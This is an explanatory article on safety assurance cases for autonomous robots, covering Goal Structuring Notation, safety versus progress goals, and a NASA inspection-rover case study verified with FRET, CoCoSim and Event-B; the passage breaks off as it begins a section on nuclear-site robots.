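# Assurance cases for autonomous robots: arguing from goals to evidence that a system is safe enough

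## What an assurance case is and how to read a goal structure

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. The property might be security, reliability or the ability to finish a job. If the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, military aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, and a regulator or independent assessor often reads them before the system goes into service. Safety cases for robots and vehicles that make their own decisions are newer, and they are harder to write because nobody can list in advance every situation such a machine will meet. Passing a fixed set of tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a pump or a railway signal.

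A safety claim includes the setting in which the system will be used. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) uses the example of a house brick. Nobody can argue that a brick is safe in general, because its safety depends on what someone does with it. For a robot, the setting is its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the argument must hold.

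### Why engineers began to draw their arguments

Under older safety regulation, an operator that followed the regulator's rules was considered safe. In Britain, the Robens Report of 1972 proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable accidents in the industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the industry made many other changes after the disaster, so the figure doesn't show how much safety cases contributed.

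Most early cases were long prose reports. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of them, complained of hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He reprinted a passage from a real industrial case in which the writer carries forward assumptions from one document, cites "hazard 17" in another, and adds that somebody will need to introduce operating limits while somebody gathers more data. A reader can't easily tell from this whether hazard 17 is under control. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, writing in 1995, often found a convincing argument in such reports after annotating and cross-referencing them, but wrote, in a passage Rushby quotes, that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

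Their group at the University of York had by then begun work on the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams an argument as linked goals, strategies, evidence and context. According to University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. But engineers needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based methods for writing software requirements. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, fixed the meaning of the symbols and added a step-by-step method for using them. A group of users published a community standard in 2011, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains. The third version is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

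### A goal structure for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines along a corridor. The example below is invented and much smaller than a real case, but it contains every basic element of GSN. Each indented line supports or qualifies the nearest line above it that is indented one level less. A hazard here is a state or event that can lead to harm.

- Goal G1: The delivery robot is acceptably safe in the level 2 corridor.
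  - Context C1: The corridor is flat and 2.4 metres wide. Staff, patients and visitors use it, and lamps light it day and night.
  - Context C2: "Acceptably safe" means within the hospital's limit for each hazard. For striking a person, the limit is once in 10,000 encounters.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each hazard on the hazard list.
    - Context C3: Hazard list, version 1 (the robot strikes a person; the robot blocks the fire door).
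    - Assumption A1: The list contains every credible hazard.
    - Justification J1: The hospital's safety board reviews risks hazard by hazard.
    - Goal G2: The robot strikes people no more often than the limit allows.
      - Solution Sn1: Report of 500 stopping tests, none ending in contact.
    - Goal G3: The robot blocks the fire door no more often than the limit allows. (Undeveloped.)

A goal is a claim, which must be a full sentence that could be true or false. It is drawn as a rectangle. The strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, gives the author's reasoning for splitting G1 into G2 and G3. The solution, drawn as a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a proof. Its name misleads newcomers, because it doesn't solve anything or make a claim.

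Three kinds of element qualify the argument without supporting it. Context defines terms and states where a claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Both apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to. A justification explains why the author chose a strategy or worded a goal in a certain way, and it applies only to that strategy or goal. G3 is an undeveloped goal, which means it has no subgoals or evidence yet. A small hollow diamond marks it on a diagram.

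Arrows with solid heads point from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may never form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

Context is the least settled of these elements. Rushby recounts an analysis by Patrick Graydon of NASA, who found that context can be read as a claim that the real system matches the description, as extra information, or as a definition of a term in the goal. Two people who sign the same diagram under different readings have agreed to different things. If "lamps light it day and night" is a claim about the corridor, someone has to check the lamps. If it is a definition, the case does not apply during a power cut, and the robot should not be moving then. Graydon preferred the definition reading.

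Rushby also complains that GSN lets an author draw an arrow directly from a goal to its subgoals and leave out the strategy when it seems obvious. Different readers may then supply different reasoning for the same step.

SCSC states in its standard that the boxes and arrows do not make an argument true. The public inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 described GSN as a useful way to present a complex safety argument, but found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors".

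### What "safe enough" refers to

G1 says "acceptably" safe because, as Kelly notes, absolute safety is unobtainable. Whether a system is safe enough always depends on an acceptance criterion, the stated standard against which people judge it. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends that a case communicate, among other things, the criterion, the reasons for choosing it and the result of comparing the system with it. Aviation has a strict criterion. Under the American rule that Rushby describes, failures that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

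In the corridor example, C2 gives the hospital's limit of one strike in 10,000 encounters. Without it, a reader could not tell that the 500 contact-free tests in Sn1 are too few to show that the robot is safe enough. If the chance of a strike in one encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 500 and p = 0.006, that is about 5%. So the tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only strike rates above roughly 6 in 1,000, which is sixty times the hospital's limit. To show that the robot meets the limit, the team would need about 30,000 clean tests or some other kind of evidence, such as a proof about the braking controller.

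### Safety goals and progress goals

A hospital buys a robot to deliver medicines and also wants it not to hit people. The claim that the robot will deliver the medicines is of a different logical kind from the claim that it will not hit anyone.

A safety goal is a claim that something bad never happens. A progress goal is a claim that something wanted does happen. Computer scientists have drawn the same distinction since the 1970s under the names safety property and liveness property, and they write the two in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things unfold over time. The sign □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

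- Safety goal: □ ¬bad ("always, not bad"). For the robot: □ ¬strike.
- Progress goal: ◇ good ("eventually, good"). For one delivery: ◇ delivered.

For a robot that works all day, the useful progress goal is □(accepted → ◇ delivered), which means that whenever the robot accepts a delivery, it eventually completes it. The "bad" event in a safety goal need not be an injury. For example, "The robot never leaves a parcel at the wrong ward" is also a safety goal.

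A robot can meet its collision goals without ever making a delivery. Suppose it never moves, and a contact counts as a strike only if the robot is moving at the time. Its speed is always zero, so no strike ever occurs and □ ¬strike holds. The same reasoning works for any other collision goal that depends on the robot's own motion. But a delivery requires the robot to be at the ward at some point, and this robot is always at its charging station. "Delivered" is therefore false at every moment, so ◇ delivered is false and every delivery the robot accepts breaks the progress goal. Hillel Wayne observes more generally, in his newsletter Computer Things, that a system that just sits there never does anything bad or good. A robot that no hospital could use would satisfy a safety case that rests only on collision goals, which is why an inspection rover's requirements, for instance, have to cover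 visiting the inspection points as well as avoiding obstacles.

The two kinds of goal also need different evidence. If a robot violates a safety goal, a recording up to the moment of violation proves it. No finite recording can prove that a robot has violated a progress goal with no deadline, such as "eventually deliver", because the robot might still deliver tomorrow. Engineers often solve this problem by adding a deadline, such as delivery within fifteen minutes. The deadline turns the progress goal into a safety goal in the logician's sense, because a recording of those fifteen minutes can show that the robot failed to deliver on time. A robot that does nothing then no longer satisfies every safety goal, though it still satisfies the collision goals.

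Safety goals and progress goals also need different proofs. To prove a safety goal, an engineer usually looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step the system can take and rules out the bad event. For the robot, it might be that the gap to the nearest person always exceeds the stopping distance. To prove a progress goal, the engineer looks for a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of corridor segments left to travel. This proof must also assume that obstructions eventually clear, because if a visitor parks a trolley across the corridor and never moves it, the robot cannot arrive however good its software is.

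### When the subgoals are enough

A decomposition is sound when the subgoals, together with the stated assumptions, are enough for the parent goal. For the corridor robot the step is

(G2 and G3 and A1) → G1

and a reviewer tests it by looking for a situation, inside the operating domain, in which the subgoals are true and the parent goal is false.

For example, the robot halts to let a bed go past, as its designers intended, and a patient with a walking frame comes round the corner and falls over it. The robot was stationary, so it struck nobody, and the fire door is clear. If such falls happen often enough, G1 is false even though G2 and G3 are both true. Assumption A1, which states that the list contains every credible hazard, would close this gap if it were true, but nobody put "a person falls over the stationary robot" on the list. More stopping tests would not help. The author has to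 add the hazard, write a new subgoal for it and find evidence for that subgoal.

An argument over hazards therefore depends on the claim that the list of hazards is complete, and assuming this without evidence is poor support. When Rushby rewrote the worked example from the GSN standard, he supported the claim with a description of the hazard analysis and reasons to believe that the method finds all the hazards.

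Rushby found two further weaknesses in the same example, which concerns an unnamed control system with three hazards. First, the example covers each hazard separately and never considers combinations. In the hospital, smoke could blind the robot's scanner and send people running past it at the same time, and tests of each danger alone would miss the worst case. Second, the top goal rests on two unconnected subgoals, one about hazards and one about how rigorously a team developed the software. In his revision, the claim about software supports the calculation of how often particular hazards occur. The example had these gaps even though it was written to teach the notation, but Rushby could find them by reading it, which is arguably a point in the notation's favour.

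Splitting a system into its parts raises a similar problem. Rushby points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Some properties can be shown part by part. If three stages of a controller take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole meets a limit of 10 milliseconds as long as passing data between them takes at most 1 millisecond. The author has to explain why showing the property for the parts also shows it for the whole.

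Suppose a robot has a backup scanner, so that either scanner A or scanner B is enough to keep it safe. Splitting the goal into "scanner A works or scanner B works" would let an author argue only for the case where A works, even though nobody knows in advance which scanner will survive. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, would require three subclaims, one each for A working alone, B working alone, and both working together, because two working units can interfere with each other. The author must also address the chance that both fail at once.

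The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed and Bloomfield and Rushby favour. Its claims correspond to GSN's goals, its arguments to strategies and its evidence to solutions. The diagrams look similar, but in practice CAE authors put more effort than GSN authors into the written reasons for each step and less into the overall structure. In Assurance 2.0, a recent and stricter form of CAE, a step usually has a side-claim that states the condition under which the subclaims suffice, for example that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* that the subclaims and side-claim together should logically entail the parent claim, and that authors should flag any step that falls short of this. Many safety arguments fall short because they rest on strong reasons rather than proof, but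 reviewers can use the flags to find the steps that need closer scrutiny.

Reviewers record their objections as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, "The list leaves out people who fall over the stationary robot" is a defeater aimed at A1. In GSN, a reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the defeater to its target and puts a large cross through any element that is defeated.

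Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with an electric light. The argument that a newly installed light is OK rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring each being OK. One defeater to the side-claim that these three conditions are sufficient is that all three may work today but fail soon. The electrician can answer this for the bulb, which is a long-life LED. Nobody has yet answered it for the switch or the wiring, so the top claim remains unsupported and the author has to extend the case to cover future failure. If the electrician had refuted the defeater entirely, Bloomfield and colleagues would have kept it in the file as a note for later readers with the same worry. The author can also openly accept a defeater as a residual risk if the risk is small enough.

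A software tool can check that every line of argument ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted risk, and it can trace an unanswered defeater up to the top claim. But a person has to judge whether people falling over a parked robot is a credible hazard.

### Patterns

The argument over hazards would suit a floor-cleaning robot or a forklift as well as the hospital's delivery robot. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, had noticed the same approaches recurring from one safety case to the next, especially within a single industry, and proposed writing them down as argument patterns. A pattern is a reusable template with blanks to fill in for a particular system. GSN has extra symbols for this. Curly brackets hold the blanks, a solid ball on an arrow means "repeat", a hollow ball means "optional" and a solid diamond means "choose". Here is a pattern in three lines:

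- Goal: {Robot} is acceptably safe in {place}.
  - Goal, repeated for each {hazard} on the list: {Robot} keeps {hazard} within its limit.
    - Solution, choose one: {proof} or {test report}.

Filling the blanks with the facts of one system is called instantiation. For the hospital, with the longer hazard list, it gives:

- Goal: The delivery robot is acceptably safe in the level 2 corridor.
  - Goal: The delivery robot keeps strikes on people within their limit.
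    - Solution: Report of 30,000 stopping tests.
  - Goal: The delivery robot keeps blockages of the fire door within their limit.
    - Solution: Proof that the route planner never chooses a stopping place near the door.
  - Goal: The delivery robot keeps falls over the stationary robot within their limit.
    - Solution: Report of a trial with warning lights and sounds.

Most of this is mechanical. *Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015) presents an algorithm that fills in a pattern from a table of data. Denney and Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, built it into AdvoCATE, an assurance-case tool. Published patterns range from single steps like this one to SACE, a set that covers a whole autonomous system.

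SCSC recommends that a pattern's diagram come with a written description that covers, among other things, when the pattern applies, what mistakes people make with it and what work remains once the blanks are filled. Rushby thinks that the conditions for using a pattern are much harder to specify for a large template than for a single step, and that using a large template soundly depends on human judgement. The corridor example shows why judgement is needed. If the author had filled in the pattern from version 1 of the hazard list, the result would have had two subgoals, both with evidence beneath them, and no blank or hollow diamond to suggest that anything was missing.

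## An inspection rover: keeping it safe and finishing the job

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021), Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, the University of Manchester and Maynooth University built an assurance case for a rover that has to survive and also finish its inspection. They invented the rover to try out a method, and nobody built the complete system, so they describe their safety case as an interim version. They published their models and requirements, and a reader can follow the case from a hazard down to a mathematical proof.

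The rover works indoors, on a floor divided into a square grid of known size. Some cells contain obstacles and some are hotter than they should be. The rover has to drive to each hot cell, or heat point, and recharge when it needs to. The first design had seven components:

- Vision detects obstacles.
- Infrared finds the heat points.
- The Battery Monitor reports the charge.
- The Goal Reasoning Agent picks the next destination, which is the hottest heat point unless the rover has to recharge.
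- The Planner computes routes to the destination that avoid the obstacles.
- The Plan Reasoning Agent picks the shortest route.
- The Interface turns the route into commands for the hardware, and signals when the rover has arrived or needs to recharge.

The software's own name for the destination is "goal", which has nothing to do with the goals in an argument.

### Seven steps and four tools

After describing the system, which they number step 0, the authors took seven steps:

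1. Build a first model in Simulink, a widely used program for drawing and simulating control systems.
2. Analyse the hazards.
3. Choose mitigations and write the safety requirements.
4. Revise the model to include the mitigations.
5. Translate the requirements into formal logic.
6. Verify and simulate the whole system and its components.
7. Document the results and build the safety case.

Four specialists shared the work and repeated some of these steps: one in safety, one in requirements, one in checking Simulink models and one in verifying robots. The robot verification specialist also served as the expert on the rover.

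They used four main tools, the first three from NASA. AdvoCATE, an assurance-case tool, held the list of hazards and the argument. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) turns restricted English into logic. CoCoSim checks Simulink models against requirements. Event-B is a modelling language based on set theory, with software that helps engineers prove properties of a model.

Engineers who combine several formal tools usually write translators between them, which are hard to get right. Bourbouh and colleagues relied on one existing translation, from FRET to CoCoSim, and otherwise used the assurance case to connect the tools' results. Each result supports a goal, and they have to explain in the argument why a proof about one model counts as evidence about the same rover in another model.

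### Two hazards and three requirements

In step 2 the safety specialist went through the rover's functions, asking how each could fail and what would follow. This produced 25 hazards, with two at the top: losing the rover, and finishing the inspection before visiting all the heat points. Most of a hazard list consists of causes of other hazards. A flat battery and a collision, for instance, are both ways to lose the rover. From the two top hazards the team derived three requirements:

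- R1: The rover shall not run out of battery.
- R2: It shall not hit an obstacle.
- R3: It shall visit every heat point that is reachable.

R1 and R2 are safety goals, and R3 is a progress goal. Many hazard analyses would leave out an unfinished inspection because it injures nobody. The team counted it as a hazard, so they treated finishing the inspection the same way as avoiding a crash.

R3 is also stricter than the hazard behind it. A rover that drives up and down the same corridor forever breaks R3 but avoids the hazard as worded, because an inspection that never ends cannot end too early.

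The team then derived 25 child requirements from the three, each for a particular component, for a total of 28. The full list is in a NASA memorandum, *Integration and evaluation of the AdvoCATE, FRET, CoCoSim, and Event-B tools* (Bourbouh, 2020).

### The battery hazard on a bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has one hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left stop a cause from leading to the hazard, while recovery barriers on the right limit the damage once the hazard has occurred. AdvoCATE generates these diagrams from the hazard list and connects them, since the hazard in one diagram can be a cause in another.

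Bourbouh and colleagues chose three mitigations for the hazard of running out of battery. They formally analysed the navigation system and the battery controller. They fixed the charging station's position in advance, so that the rover can estimate at any point whether it has enough charge to get there. And they have the rover abandon its mission and return to the charger if the battery drains faster than they assumed. They also put a recovery barrier between the hazard and the loss of the rover. Formal analysis is an odd item among the mitigations because engineers do it beforehand, so it can find a fault in the design but can't help a rover that is already operating.

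The mitigations changed the design so that the rover computes two routes, one from its current position to the destination and one from the destination to the charger. If the charge is too low for both routes together, a recharge flag becomes true and the Goal Reasoning Agent must choose the charger as its destination. The team also added a Map Validator, which checks that the starting position, charger, obstacles and heat points all occupy different cells, and that Vision recognises the same starting position the user entered.

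### From English to logic

FRET accepts requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. A sentence has up to six parts: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. R1 goes through four versions:

- English: The rover shall not run out of battery.
- FRETISH: Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0.
- Logic: H(battery > 0).
- Contract for the checking tool: guarantee battery > 0.

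A person writes the first two, and software produces the others. H stands for "historically" and means "at every moment up to now". If H(battery > 0) is true at every step of a run, the charge never reaches zero during that run, as the safety goal □(battery > 0) requires.

The team used past-time logic because the checking tools for the Simulink model support nothing else. A formula in this logic can express that the rover has visited every heat point by the time the inspection ends, but not that the inspection will eventually end. So whatever the tools proved about R3 is a safety property in the logician's sense, and it doesn't guarantee that the rover will finish the inspection.

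Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, note that FRET interprets a FRETISH requirement with no timing word as "eventually". "Navigation shall satisfy battery > 0" would therefore mean that the charge is above zero at some moment, which is true of any rover that starts with some charge. Leaving out "always" would turn the safety goal into a progress goal. Of the 28 rover requirements, they count 13 that use "eventually" or have no timing word.

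The child requirement R1.2 covers what happens when the recharge flag becomes true:

- English: The charger shall be the next destination whenever the recharge flag is set to true.
- FRETISH: if recharge GRA shall immediately satisfy goal = chargePosition.
- Logic: H((recharge ∧ (Y ¬recharge ∨ FTP)) → goal = chargePosition).

GRA is the Goal Reasoning Agent, Y means "at the previous step" and FTP means "this is the first step". The formula therefore applies only when the flag changes from false to true, or at the first step. If the flag stays true for three steps, software that chose the charger at the first and a heat point at the second would satisfy R1.2. The English sentence can mean this, or it can mean that the charger stays the destination for as long as the flag is true. The team's implementation keeps the charger as the destination, so the ambiguity doesn't affect this rover, but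 someone writing a new implementation from R1.2 alone could wrongly let the destination change while the flag is still true.

Newer versions of FRET have a second type of condition, which begins with "whenever" and applies at every step when it is true. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) found that having to choose between the two types made them think about which one they meant.

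### The recharge rule in numbers

Suppose the battery holds 20 units, the rover uses one unit per cell, and it has 11 units left. The hottest unvisited heat point is 4 cells away, and the charger is 6 cells from there. The whole trip would use 4 + 6 = 10 units, so the flag stays false and the rover sets off. It reaches the heat point with 7 units. The next heat point is 3 cells away and 7 cells from the charger, so going there and then to the charger would use 3 + 7 = 10 units, more than the rover has. The flag becomes true, and the rover drives the 6 cells to the charger and arrives with 1 unit.

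If the rover had started with exactly 10 units, it would reach the charger with nothing left, and "battery > 0" would be false at that moment. The rover therefore has to start with more charge than the two routes use.

The rule works because of an invariant: the charge always exceeds the cost of getting to the charger. Let c be the charge when the rover sets off, d the number of cells to the destination and h the number from there to the charger. The rule requires

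c > d + h.

After k cells the rover has c − k units, and carrying on to the destination and then to the charger costs (d − k) + h. Subtracting k from both sides of the first inequality gives

c − k > (d − k) + h,

so the rover can still get home with something to spare. When it reaches the destination, k equals d and the charge is greater than h. It then either has enough for another trip or goes straight to the charger. If the invariant is true when the mission begins, the charge never reaches zero.

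A simpler rule would be to recharge whenever the charge falls to some fixed level. Etumi and colleagues list a requirement of this form for Int-Ball2, a free-flying camera robot on the International Space Station. A fixed level of 5 units would strand the rover if it were 6 cells from the charger when it turned back. A fixed level is safe only if it leaves enough charge to reach the charger from the farthest place the robot can be.

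All of this assumes that the rover uses one unit per cell. If a worn battery loses 1.5 units per cell, the rover that set off with 11 units reaches the heat point with 5 and needs 9 to get home. Aborting the mission then is too late, so the third mitigation works only if the rover detects the extra drain well before it arrives. The formal model is little help with this because it in effect treats each trip as a single step, with no chance for anything to go wrong along the way. Bourbouh and colleagues note that the model's recharge flag is always the opposite of its "arrived" signal, so the model cannot represent a rover that is partway there.

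### Does "reachable" mean within battery range?

R3 applies only to reachable heat points. The most natural reading is that a heat point is reachable if a clear path leads to it, but then R3 can conflict with R1. Suppose a clear path leads to a heat point 12 cells from the charger. The round trip takes 24 units of charge, and the battery holds 20. Under the recharge rule the rover never goes, so R3 fails. If it goes anyway and tries to return, it runs out of power 4 cells short of the charger, so R1 fails. The rover could technically satisfy both requirements by driving out and parking there permanently with 8 units left, provided that a parked rover uses no power. But the owner would still have lost the rover, which is the hazard that led to R1.

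So "reachable" has to include battery range. If B is the full charge and d is the length of the shortest clear path from the charger, a heat point is within range when

2d < B.

With 20 units, that means up to 9 cells. (A fully charged rover that starts its mission away from the charger may be able to reach a farther point on its first trip.) Under this definition R1 and R3 are compatible, because every full charge is enough for at least one more visit. The number of unvisited points can fall by at least one per charge until none are left, and a proof of a progress goal needs a shrinking quantity of this kind.

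Changing the definition in R3 alone is not enough, however. The child requirement R3.3 tells the Goal Reasoning Agent how to choose, and in ordinary notation it reads

¬recharge → ∀i (¬visited[i] → heat[goal] ≥ heat[i]),

where i ranges over the cells of the grid. When the rover is not recharging, its destination must be at least as hot as every unvisited cell. The formula does not mention reachability at all.

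Suppose the rover is at the charger with a full battery, the hottest heat point is 12 cells away, and a cooler one is 5 cells away. R3.3 makes the rover choose the hottest point. The round trip would need 24 units of charge, so the flag becomes true and the destination becomes the charger, where the rover already is. It then has to choose the hottest unvisited point again, and the cycle repeats. The rover never leaves, so it misses the cooler point too, although that round trip needs only 10 units. A heat point walled in by obstacles would have the same effect unless some component removed it from the map first, and the checks the paper describes for the Map Validator would not do so. The fix is to make the agent choose the hottest unvisited point within range.

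This stuck rover keeps its battery above zero, hits nothing and never finishes its inspection early, so it violates only R3. Tests on small grids could easily miss the problem. On an empty 4 by 4 grid, with moves along rows and columns, no cell is more than 6 moves from any other, so any battery with more than 12 units covers every round trip.

### What the team proved

CoCoSim translates a Simulink model into Lustre, a language for programs that run in steps, and passes it to Kind2, a model checker. A model checker searches for a possible behaviour of the model that breaks a requirement. To keep the problem small, the team gave each component a contract, which states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. Kind2 then checked whether the contracts together imply the requirement on the whole system. This is the test for a sound decomposition,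 applied to child requirements instead of subgoals, with Kind2 searching for counterexamples.

A poster by Bourbouh and colleagues gives most of the running times below. For R3 on the smallest grid, it lists the same 0.487 seconds as for R1. This is probably a copying error, since the paper reports minutes.

| Grid | R1: never run out of battery | R3: visit every reachable heat point |
|---|---|---|
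| 3 by 3 | 0.5 seconds | minutes |
| 4 by 4 | 2.4 seconds | 9 hours |
| 5 by 5 | 4.3 seconds | no result after 2 days |

**Battery.** According to the paper, Kind2 proved R1 in under 20 seconds because it had to consider only two components, the Interface and the Battery Monitor. The proof shows that the charge never reaches zero if these two components keep to their contracts. The paper's detailed component checks are of the Goal Reasoning Agent and the planner, so the two contracts that R1 depends on remain assumptions. Someone would also have to show that the real battery drains as the model assumes and that the charge reading is accurate.

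**Collisions.** The team could not verify R2 for the whole rover, because it involves Vision and they had no CoCoSim model of Vision. They turned to Event-B and proved a narrower property, child requirement R2.5, about a simple model of the planner:

∀p, x (p ∈ PlanSet ∧ x ∈ p → x ∉ Obs).

Under R2.5, no route in the set of plans contains a cell from the set of obstacles, Obs. The Event-B proof applies to sets in general and does not search through cases, so it does not depend on a particular grid size. But Obs contains only the obstacles reported to the planner. If Vision misses a chair, a route straight through the chair satisfies R2.5. The rover can also hit something while R2.5 holds if someone puts a chair down after the planner has finished, or if the wheels slip and the rover leaves its route. The claim that the rover does not collide therefore has support for the planner but none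 for Vision.

According to the 2025 paper by Farrell and colleagues, the team put six requirements into the Event-B model. Four went in as axioms, which a model takes as given. Only R2.5 and R3.4 (the requirement to choose the shortest path) went in as invariants, which the software had to prove.

**Coverage.** Kind2 proved R3 on grids of up to 4 by 4, but proofs for larger grids had not finished after several days. One reason is that the list of visited cells has 2⁹ = 512 possible values on a 3 by 3 grid, 65,536 on a 4 by 4 grid and about 34 million on a 5 by 5 grid, before counting the possible temperatures, obstacles and positions. R3 also involves a loop, since the Interface's output affects the next choice of destination, which in turn affects the Interface. The team checked R3.3 separately on a simple implementation of the Goal Reasoning Agent and again got no further than 4 by 4.

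A 16-cell floor is smaller than any inspection site that would need a rover. Checking the design on a grid this small is a good way to find mistakes, since many faults in logic show up there. Extending the result to a whole building needs a separate argument, which the paper does not give. Even on 16 cells, the proof covers only the heat points that Infrared has found.

### The argument above the proof

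In step 7, AdvoCATE generated the skeleton of the argument from the hazards, mitigations, requirements and evidence, and the team extended it by hand, partly with existing argument patterns. The fragment about the battery has two branches, one for the causes of the hazard and one for R1. With the wording shortened, it looks like this:

- Goal: The rover's design controls the hazard of running out of battery.
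  - Goals about each cause of the hazard.
  - Goal G14: The design meets R1.
    - Goal G3-A1: The formal version of R1 is correct.
    - Goal G4-A1: CoCoSim's results are trustworthy.
    - Goal G5-A1: The different models of the design are consistent.
    - Goal G6-A1: CoCoSim's result for R1 is valid.

The four subgoals spell out assumptions that would have stayed implicit if the Kind2 report had been attached directly to G14.

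G3-A1 is about translation. FRET's developers have automated checks to test whether it turns FRETISH into the right logic, but only a person can judge whether the FRETISH sentence means the same as the original English. The reviewer has to catch mistakes such as the missing "always" and the two readings of R1.2.

For G4-A1, the team argued that each link in the tool chain works, including the translation from Simulink to Lustre. G5-A1 exists because the rover is modelled in AdvoCATE, Simulink, Kind2 and Event-B, and a proof about one version doesn't apply to another if the two differ. The team first gave each cell a pair of coordinates, then switched to a single number to make the proofs easier. Counting from zero on a 4 by 4 grid, the cell at column 1, row 2 becomes 9 if the cells are numbered along the rows and 6 if they are numbered down the columns. If two models used different numbering,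 each could pass its own checks while the rover drove to the wrong place. The team compared the models by hand where no automatic comparison existed.

G6-A1 covers the proof itself, along with the properties of other components and the unstated assumptions that it relies on.

The four subgoals make a reasonable case that the design meets R1, but not that the physical rover does. All four can be true and the battery can still run flat if it is worn or if the rover's estimate of its own position is wrong. The rover with 11 units and a 10-cell trip has one unit to spare, so if the estimate is wrong by two cells, it stops short of the charger. One of the 28 requirements is that the position the rover recognises is its actual position. According to the paper, this could not be proved and would need physical testing, and everything else depends on it.

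They suggest that requirements like this one are still worth formalising, because engineers can generate runtime monitors from them. A monitor that detected a position mismatch or unexpected battery drain could serve as a recovery barrier on the bow-tie diagram.

### The effort, and what the authors thought later

Running the proofs was a small part of the work. Bourbouh and colleagues report that fitting the results into the assurance case took "intensive cooperation" between the assurance and formal methods experts, who had to work out, largely ad hoc, how the tools depended on each other and which unstated assumptions each analysis relied on. AdvoCATE could not import some results automatically, so they typed in the details. They also had to edit some of the contracts that FRET generated.

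To make the proofs go through, the team not only renumbered the cells but also rearranged the hierarchy of components and made the model output its remaining charge. Because the design depended on the verification tools in this way, the team recommends choosing them early. That is sensible for a new design, but a company with a finished robot would find it much harder to follow.

Seven of the 28 requirements, including R3.3, needed a phrase such as "for every cell", which FRET could not express. The team wrote placeholders and replaced them with proper quantifiers in the generated code. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues reviewed the rover and three other projects (an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator and an arm for grasping spent rocket stages) and were still asking for FRET to support quantifiers. But they found it useful, especially for discussing requirements with engineers, who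 could compare its diagrams with what they intended.

Their other complaint, which matters more for an assurance case, is that FRET lets a user label one requirement as the child of another without checking that the two are related, let alone that meeting the children is enough to meet the parent. In the rover study, Kind2 checked that the children were enough for R1 and, on small grids, for R3. Nobody checked this for R2, but its list of child requirements looks the same as those under R1 and R3.

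The rover team had wanted requirements with probabilities, because it is hard to guarantee that a physical battery will always behave as required. FRET now has a field for probabilities, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes its use on a robot that helps people to dress. The designers of that robot had asked for a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions and had to replace this with a number. There has been less progress on requirements about faults. When Etumi and colleagues showed five new requirement patterns for space robots to five experts, almost all of the experts remarked that none of the patterns dealt with errors, faults or recovery. The experts' proposed additions included battery management.

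The rover study also doesn't solve the problem of keeping evidence up to date. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared the study with other work and judged that it covered every stage of the process except maintaining links from claims to evidence. If an engineer fits a battery that drains faster, somebody has to remember that the proof of R1 assumed the old one. Yan and colleagues have automated much of this maintenance for robots modelled in their own language, RoboChart, so that a change to the model can trigger new checks and update the case. A person still has to put each requirement into a structured template first, and if a check fails, an engineer has to open the verification tool to find out why.

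## Robots on nuclear sites: a separate guard or a verified controller

Unlike the rover team, the company that holds the licence for a British nuclear site has a regulator to satisfy. The company has to show that a robot is safe before it starts work, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can challenge the argument. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) wrote a safety case to find out whether the existing rules could accommodate a robot that makes its own decisions. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in north-west England, commented on the safety case.

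The assurance case is for a hypothetical robot because no suitable deployment was available. The robot floats on a storage pond, a pool more than 10 metres deep that holds spent reactor fuel, and surveys the contents. It steers partly by machine learning, including an image classifier, and partly by logical rules. Some parts of the case are placeholders because the documents they would cite don't exist.

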